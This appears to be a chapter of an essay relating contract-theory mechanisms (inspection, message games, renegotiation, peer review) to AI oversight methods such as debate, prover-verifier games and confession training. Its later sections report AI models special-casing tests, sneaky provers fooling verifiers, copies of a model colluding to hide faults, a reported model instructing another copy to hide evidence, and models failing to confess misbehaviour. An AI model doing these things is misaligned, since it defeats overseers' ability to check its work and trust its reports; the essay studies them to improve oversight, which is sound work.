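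*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies selective inspection to businesses' purchases of text or code from an AI provider. The buyer cannot see which model the provider used, so the provider can save money by running a cheaper one. Under the paper's contracts, the buyer first sees a rough signal of quality, such as an answer's length or the results of a few tests. The buyer may then pay for a closer inspection, depending on that signal, and the provider's payment depends on what the buyer finds. In experiments with question answering and code generation, these contracts served buyers better than contracts that could not adapt to the first signal.

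Inspection can also use up the whole gain. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the provider 1. The rough signal carries no information, and an inspection costs 1. The buyer has to pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so it earns nothing, even though the work creates a gain of 1 before the cost of inspection.

The buyer can reduce the average cost of inspection by inspecting at random. If it inspects 1 per cent of the time and pays 100 when it finds good work, a provider who does good work still expects to receive 1, while inspection costs only 0.01 on average. The buyer can always reduce that cost further by raising the payment and inspecting less, so the model has no best contract. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a buyer may be unable to pay an enormous sum or to commit to a probability of inspection. They show that a best contract exists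 if the buyer cannot make that commitment, or if inspection can only lower the payment.

Rare inspections with large rewards are as poorly suited to training as the rare, severe fines that Wang, Du and colleagues tested. If a trainer inspects 1 per cent of answers and compares answers in groups of 16, about 85 per cent of groups will contain no inspected answer.

Inspecting after a quick first check is more promising. A lender audits bad reports because an entrepreneur gains by reporting a bad result, but a model is rewarded for high scores, so the trainer should look most closely at answers that score well. If four of 16 programs pass their tests, a language model acting as judge can read just those four for special-casing. This doesn't help good programs that the tests wrongly reject. The saving in reading also shrinks as the model being trained improves, because once 90 per cent of its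 programs pass, the judge has to read 14 or 15 of every 16.

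## Getting informed parties to report truthfully

An expert who inspects the manual often learns only what the firm and the writer already know. A court could save the expense of an inspection if it could get one of them to admit what they know. In a message game, the contract makes payments depend on what the parties say, so the court can record their statements and enforce the payments without judging whether the manual is clear.

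In the simplest message game, both sides say at the same moment whether the manual is clear, and both are fined if they disagree. If it is clear and the firm expects the writer to say so, the firm does best to say so too. But Moore and Repullo (1988) point out in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that both sides can also avoid the fine by telling the same lie. If each expects the other to say "muddled", each does best to say "muddled", even when the manual is clear. Their solution is to have the parties speak in turn and to let one challenge the other.

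### Announcement, challenge and second offer

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate the idea with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A buyer and a seller trade one item, which is worth 14 if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. They want the price to equal the value. Both can see the quality, but a court can't. Their contract works like this:

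1. The buyer announces the quality. If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller can either sell for 10 or challenge him.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and gets a second offer, to buy the item for 6. If he accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and his fine. If he refuses, she also pays a fine of 9, an outsider keeps both fines, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

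The second offer shows whether the buyer lied. If he refuses it, he has a 50% chance of getting the item, and that chance is worth half the item's value to him. He therefore accepts if the value minus 6 is more than half the value, that is, if the item is worth more than 12 to him. His fine doesn't affect this choice, because he pays it either way.

| After the buyer says "low" | High quality | Low quality |
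|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain from accepting the second offer | 14 − 6 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Buyer's gain from refusing it | 14/2 = 7 | 10/2 = 5 |
| Buyer's choice | Accept | Refuse |
| Seller's payoff if she challenges | 6 + 9 = 15 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Seller's payoff if she does not | 10 | 10 |

The seller therefore challenges a false "low" but not a true one. A buyer who lies about a good item gets 14 − 6 − 9 = −1, instead of the 0 he would get by telling the truth. So he tells the truth, the seller has nothing to challenge, and nobody pays a fine.

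Moore and Repullo show that, with this approach, a contract can achieve any rule for sharing gains if people can pay each other, fines can be large enough, and at least one other person knows each party's preferences. Tirole relies on results like this when he objects to the assumption that contracts cannot depend on observable facts.

### Small doubts about what the other side knows

The buyer tells the truth only because he expects the seller to challenge a lie, and she will challenge it only if she trusts her own judgement over his announcement. Aghion and colleagues show that even a very small doubt about her own judgement can stop her.

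Suppose half of all items are of high quality, and that the seller misjudges about one item in 100 but the buyer only one in 10,000. If buyers always reported what they saw, a seller who thought her item was good but heard the buyer say "low" would conclude that he must have seen signs of low quality. Because he makes far fewer mistakes than she does, she should be about 99.5 per cent sure that she is wrong, so she would sell for 10 without a challenge. But a buyer who foresees this can save 4 by saying "low" about a good item, so buyers will not always report what they see.

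With this pattern of errors, honesty is not even approximately an equilibrium, however rare the errors become. With a slightly different pattern, the game also has an equilibrium in which buyers always say "low" and sellers never challenge. Aghion and colleagues consider every mechanism of this type that has a finite number of moves and is meant to make a buyer pay more for a better item. They prove that for each one, some pattern of tiny errors, though not necessarily every pattern, creates a bad equilibrium.

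The writer and the firm could easily have this problem. The firm hears from customers and the writer usually doesn't, so if the firm says the manual is muddled, she may believe it even when she thought her work was good.

### Justified challenges that nobody makes

Laboratory tests found a different weakness. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) had sellers choose how much costly effort to put into raising an item's value. Both sides saw the value, and the buyer then announced a value. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a large fine and received a second offer, which was worth accepting only if he had lied. If he refused it, the seller also paid a fine and no trade took place.

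In theory, buyers should have told the truth and sellers should have worked hard. Instead, buyers usually understated the value slightly, and sellers rarely challenged these small lies. When sellers did challenge them, buyers usually refused the second offer, although accepting it would have earned them more. Across the experiment, buyers refused about 80 per cent of second offers. Given the choice, most pairs opted out of the mechanism.

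Fehr and colleagues think buyers refused because they resented the fine. Random mistakes could not explain such a high rate of refusal, and would also have led buyers to accept offers they should have refused. Two weeks before the experiment, the researchers measured how inclined each person was to retaliate. Buyers who were more inclined to retaliate told more small lies, presumably because they expected sellers to be afraid to challenge them.

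The mathematics in Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, explains why small lies are the hardest to challenge. Suppose the item is worth 200 and each fine is 100. The last two columns show what a refusal costs each side:

| Buyer's announcement | Second offer | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
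|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 195 | 5 | 195 + 100 + 100 = 395 |
| 100 | 105 | 95 | 105 + 100 + 100 = 305 |

If the buyer refuses, the seller loses the price, the fine she would have received from him, and a fine of her own. A buyer caught in the small lie will refuse if he is willing to give up little more than one cent for each dollar she loses, while a buyer caught in the large lie must be willing to give up about 31 cents. The seller can avoid this risk by not challenging the lie.

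Changing the payments did not solve the problem. In one version, buyers had a stronger reason to tell the truth and told fewer small lies. But they still refused many second offers, and only 35 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism when they could drop it. In another version, with a much smaller fine, buyers told the truth only 34.5 per cent of the time and refused 65 per cent of second offers after small lies, and 36 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism.

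In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) also found that many buyers lied even when everyone knew the item's value exactly. Many of those who lied were pessimistic about how their partners would behave.

Later designs did better. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) presents a mechanism that uses resentment by making sellers feel aggrieved exactly when they ought to challenge. It achieved high rates of truth-telling. *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage mechanism based on simultaneous reports, which in theory still works when there are small doubts about the item's value. It also performed well in experiments, and people were willing to use it. The early failures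 are therefore evidence against particular mechanisms, not against message games in general. These results don't show that a firm would use a message game in an ordinary contract.

### Tearing up the fines

The parties may also agree to ignore the contract once the game has started. Suppose the buyer falsely says "low" about the item worth 14, the seller challenges him, and he refuses the second offer. Each now expects half the item's value minus a fine, or 7 − 9 = −2. If they cancel the contract before the outsider collects the fines, they save 18, and splitting that equally leaves each with 7.

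The buyer therefore prefers refusing, which gives him 7, to accepting, which gives him −1. The seller foresees that she will earn 7 if she challenges and 10 if she stays silent, so she stays silent. The buyer can then lie safely, because the prospect of a final deal that benefits them both has removed the threat that kept him honest. MacLeod's destroyed payments have the same weakness.

Tirole's example of a research unit and its client shows how much renegotiation can limit what a contract achieves. A contract can give the research unit any share of the invention's value if the parties can't renegotiate. If they can, no contract can give it more than half, even one that brings in third parties, because the client can always pretend the invention is useless. Tirole also cites Che and Hausch's 1998 finding that, when one party's investment mainly benefits the other, the best contract that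 allows renegotiation may be no better than no contract.

Renegotiation can also help. In *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991), Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz study a principal who sees the agent's effort before a verifiable but uncertain result arrives. Suppose a cautious writer, who values money by its square root, will receive 900 if few customers complain and 100 if many do. The chance of few complaints is 80 per cent for a clear manual and 30 per cent for a muddled one. After reading the manual, but before any complaints come in, the firm offers her a fixed sum instead:

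| Manual | Average payment under the original contract | Fixed sum she values equally |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 740 | 676 |
| Muddled | 340 | 256 |

The firm saves money by offering the fixed sum, and the writer no longer bears any risk. If the firm offers only 256 for a clear manual, she can refuse and keep the original contract. Her pay therefore depends on how clear the manual is, although no court has to verify its clarity. This works only if the original contract is based on a verifiable result and the firm can make a final offer.

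### Keeping evaluation separate from production

A firm with several workers can ask one to evaluate another. In *Relational Contracts with Subjective Peer Evaluations* (2016), Joyee Deb, Jin Li and Arijit Mukherjee find that truthful evaluations are easy to get if the evaluators do not also produce. For example, an editor who earns the same fee whatever she says about the writer's manual has no reason to lie about it. With such evaluators, the firm can achieve the ideal effort even in a single transaction.

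If every worker both produces and evaluates work, the payments that encourage honest reports also affect each worker's incentive to produce, so the firm can't set the two incentives separately. Suppose two writers share a fixed fund and review each other's manuals. Each can win the larger share by writing a better manual or by giving the other's a bad review. Because the incentives are linked, the best contract for a single transaction loses part of the possible gain, though a continuing relationship can recover some of it.

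In a 2016 paper, MacLeod and Teck Yong Tan study a similar separation in contracts between a principal and an agent who each have their own information about the work. In an authority contract, the principal reports first, and the agent's pay depends only on that report. The agent's report is used only to punish the principal for lying. In a sales contract, the agent reports first and her report also affects her pay, which makes it much more complicated to get honest reports. They suggest this is one reason contracts for experts such as doctors and financial advisers are harder to design.

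### What a trainer could learn from a message game

A trainer has no money to save by lying, so a message game would be useful only for getting the model to reveal what it knows, such as whether the program it wrote merely recognises the five lists in the tests.

A trainer can't simply copy the second offer. The offer works because the buyer wants the item more when its quality is higher, so his choice reveals what he thinks of it. A model gains nothing from owning a manual, so its choice whether to buy one would reveal nothing. The trainer has to reward statements directly, so someone or something has to judge them.

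Other obstacles are smaller in training. Two models can't split a reward between them afterwards, so they can't agree to cancel a fine. A penalty also doesn't have to hurt the model. However, it can affect only what the model learns in training, whereas a contractual fine can deter a seller for as long as the contract lasts.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two models should argue over a question in front of a judge. The models take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner, so one model's gain is the other's loss. The three researchers hoped that pointing out a lie would be easier than defending one, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

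Debate can reduce how much of a long argument a judge has to check. Suppose a claim rests on two smaller claims, each of which rests on two more, and so on for ten levels, so that the argument has 1,024 statements at the bottom. If the opponent can identify a false branch at each level, the judge has to check only one of those statements. In an idealised model, this lets a judge with limited time settle a much larger class of questions than they could by reading one party's proof.

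Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters took turns revealing them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without a debate. The debaters could quote the text, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so part of each argument was verifiable.

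The benefit is less clear when the judge lacks skill instead of information. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate generally beat having a single model argue for an answer it had been assigned. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks that comparison gave mixed results.

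Khan and colleagues' experiment meets the condition of shared knowledge because both debaters read the story. The condition fails when an argument contains a flaw that neither side can find, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. If one of the 1,024 statements is false and the opponent has to guess which, the opponent will expose the flaw less than one time in a thousand.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different procedure, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The second model can win without locating the flaw in the first model's argument. The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates.

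The opposition between debaters comes entirely from the reward, and it is stronger than in a contract. In Aghion and colleagues' example, the seller keeps quiet because she trusts the buyer's judgement more than her own. A debater cannot defer like this because it has to argue for the other answer. Moore and Repullo's mechanism fines false challenges, but debate always requires one side to defend the wrong answer, which gives the model practice in defending falsehoods persuasively.

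### When both sides are copies of one model

Debaters are often copies of the same model, so only one model has to be trained. They still compete, because the winner gains a point and the loser loses one, and training reinforces whatever helped each copy win. This does not require the copies to have different goals.

Debaters need to notice different faults. If two independent reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults, only 4 per cent will get past both. If two copies of a model miss the same 20 per cent, neither will challenge the other about those faults, and all of them will get through. A debate can reveal only what the model knows but did not say.

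Two copies of a more strategic model might also cooperate by both keeping quiet about a fault. If one copy exposes the fault and wins, training will make exposure more common, so the silence lasts only if neither copy ever breaks it. After training, however, the copies no longer compete for reward, so a copy that reviews another copy's code has no reason to find a fault unless training has left it with a habit of doing so. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy to hide evidence, which is a reason not to rely on such a habit.

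A trainer can use a different model as the challenger. That model will probably have different blind spots, but if it is much weaker, it may not understand the work well enough to challenge it.

### Training a model to give answers that can be checked

Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker one could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated these steps:

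1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, practised in a helpful role, where it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier.
3. The prover also practised in a sneaky role, where it earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
4. The verifier trained again on the new solutions, including those that had fooled it.

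Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier to check. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the researchers had not trained the prover to satisfy people. When the researchers instead trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

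When the prover was trained to be clear as well as correct, its accuracy improved only about half as much as when it was trained for correctness alone. A firm might accept a similar trade-off, making its manual slightly less complete so that customers can follow it.

The sneaky prover and the verifier have opposed interests, like the buyer and the seller. The verifier resembles Deb, Li and Mukherjee's separate evaluator because it earns reward only for accurate judgements and doesn't solve the problems itself. If one model both wrote and judged solutions, and was rewarded for those that passed, it could raise its reward by judging leniently.

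But the prover and the verifier don't share the same knowledge, so the method relies instead on known answers to identify the verifier's mistakes. It therefore doesn't by itself make an uncheckable judgement checkable. A trainer has to hope that the prover's habit of writing clearly carries over to problems without known answers.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends this approach to a wider family of procedures, including some with several provers, and tests them on a graph problem and on checking code. The researchers could establish the right answers in these tasks too.

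### Rewarding admissions separately

The most direct way to find out what a model knows about its own work is to ask it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a confession, which listed the instructions the model was supposed to follow, stated whether it had followed them, and reported any uncertainty. A language model graded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession could lower the reward for the original answer.

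A small calculation shows why that separation matters. Suppose a model has special-cased the tests and an honest confession earns a reward of g. A false denial also earns g unless the grader detects it, which happens with probability q. The denial therefore loses gq on average. If admitting the cheating reduces the reward for the original answer by d, training favours confession only when

gq > d.

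If g is 1 and the grader detects one in five denials, any deduction above 0.2 makes denial the better choice. With no deduction, honesty is the better choice even if the grader rarely detects lies. MacLeod and Tan's authority contract separates the agent's pay from her report for a similar reason.

OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, including reward hacking and hidden goals. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved in 20 per cent of them, it failed to confess to about a fifth of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that training made confessions only modestly more honest, and that many failures to confess occurred because the model did not recognise its behaviour as wrong.

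With confessions, the model knows more than the grader about what it did, and no opposing party gains by exposing it. The method relies instead on telling the truth being easier than inventing a consistent lie. That is plausible when the answer itself contains the evidence, such as a list of stored outputs in a program. It is less plausible when the grader has no evidence, because q is then close to 0 and the reward gives the model almost no reason to admit anything.

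Separating the rewards also means that a confession does not discourage the misconduct, because the special-cased program keeps its full reward. The trainer can use the confession to find and repair the faulty tests, which stops later programs from earning a reward in the same way. A model that planned across samples might have a reason to conceal the fault and prevent the repair, but a model that responds only to the reward for each sample does not.

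*Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026) applied the idea to models that carry out tasks with software tools, training them to call a reporting tool whenever they acted deceptively. After this training, fewer successful attacks went undetected in situations outside the training data. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which are much less capable than the models of late 2026.
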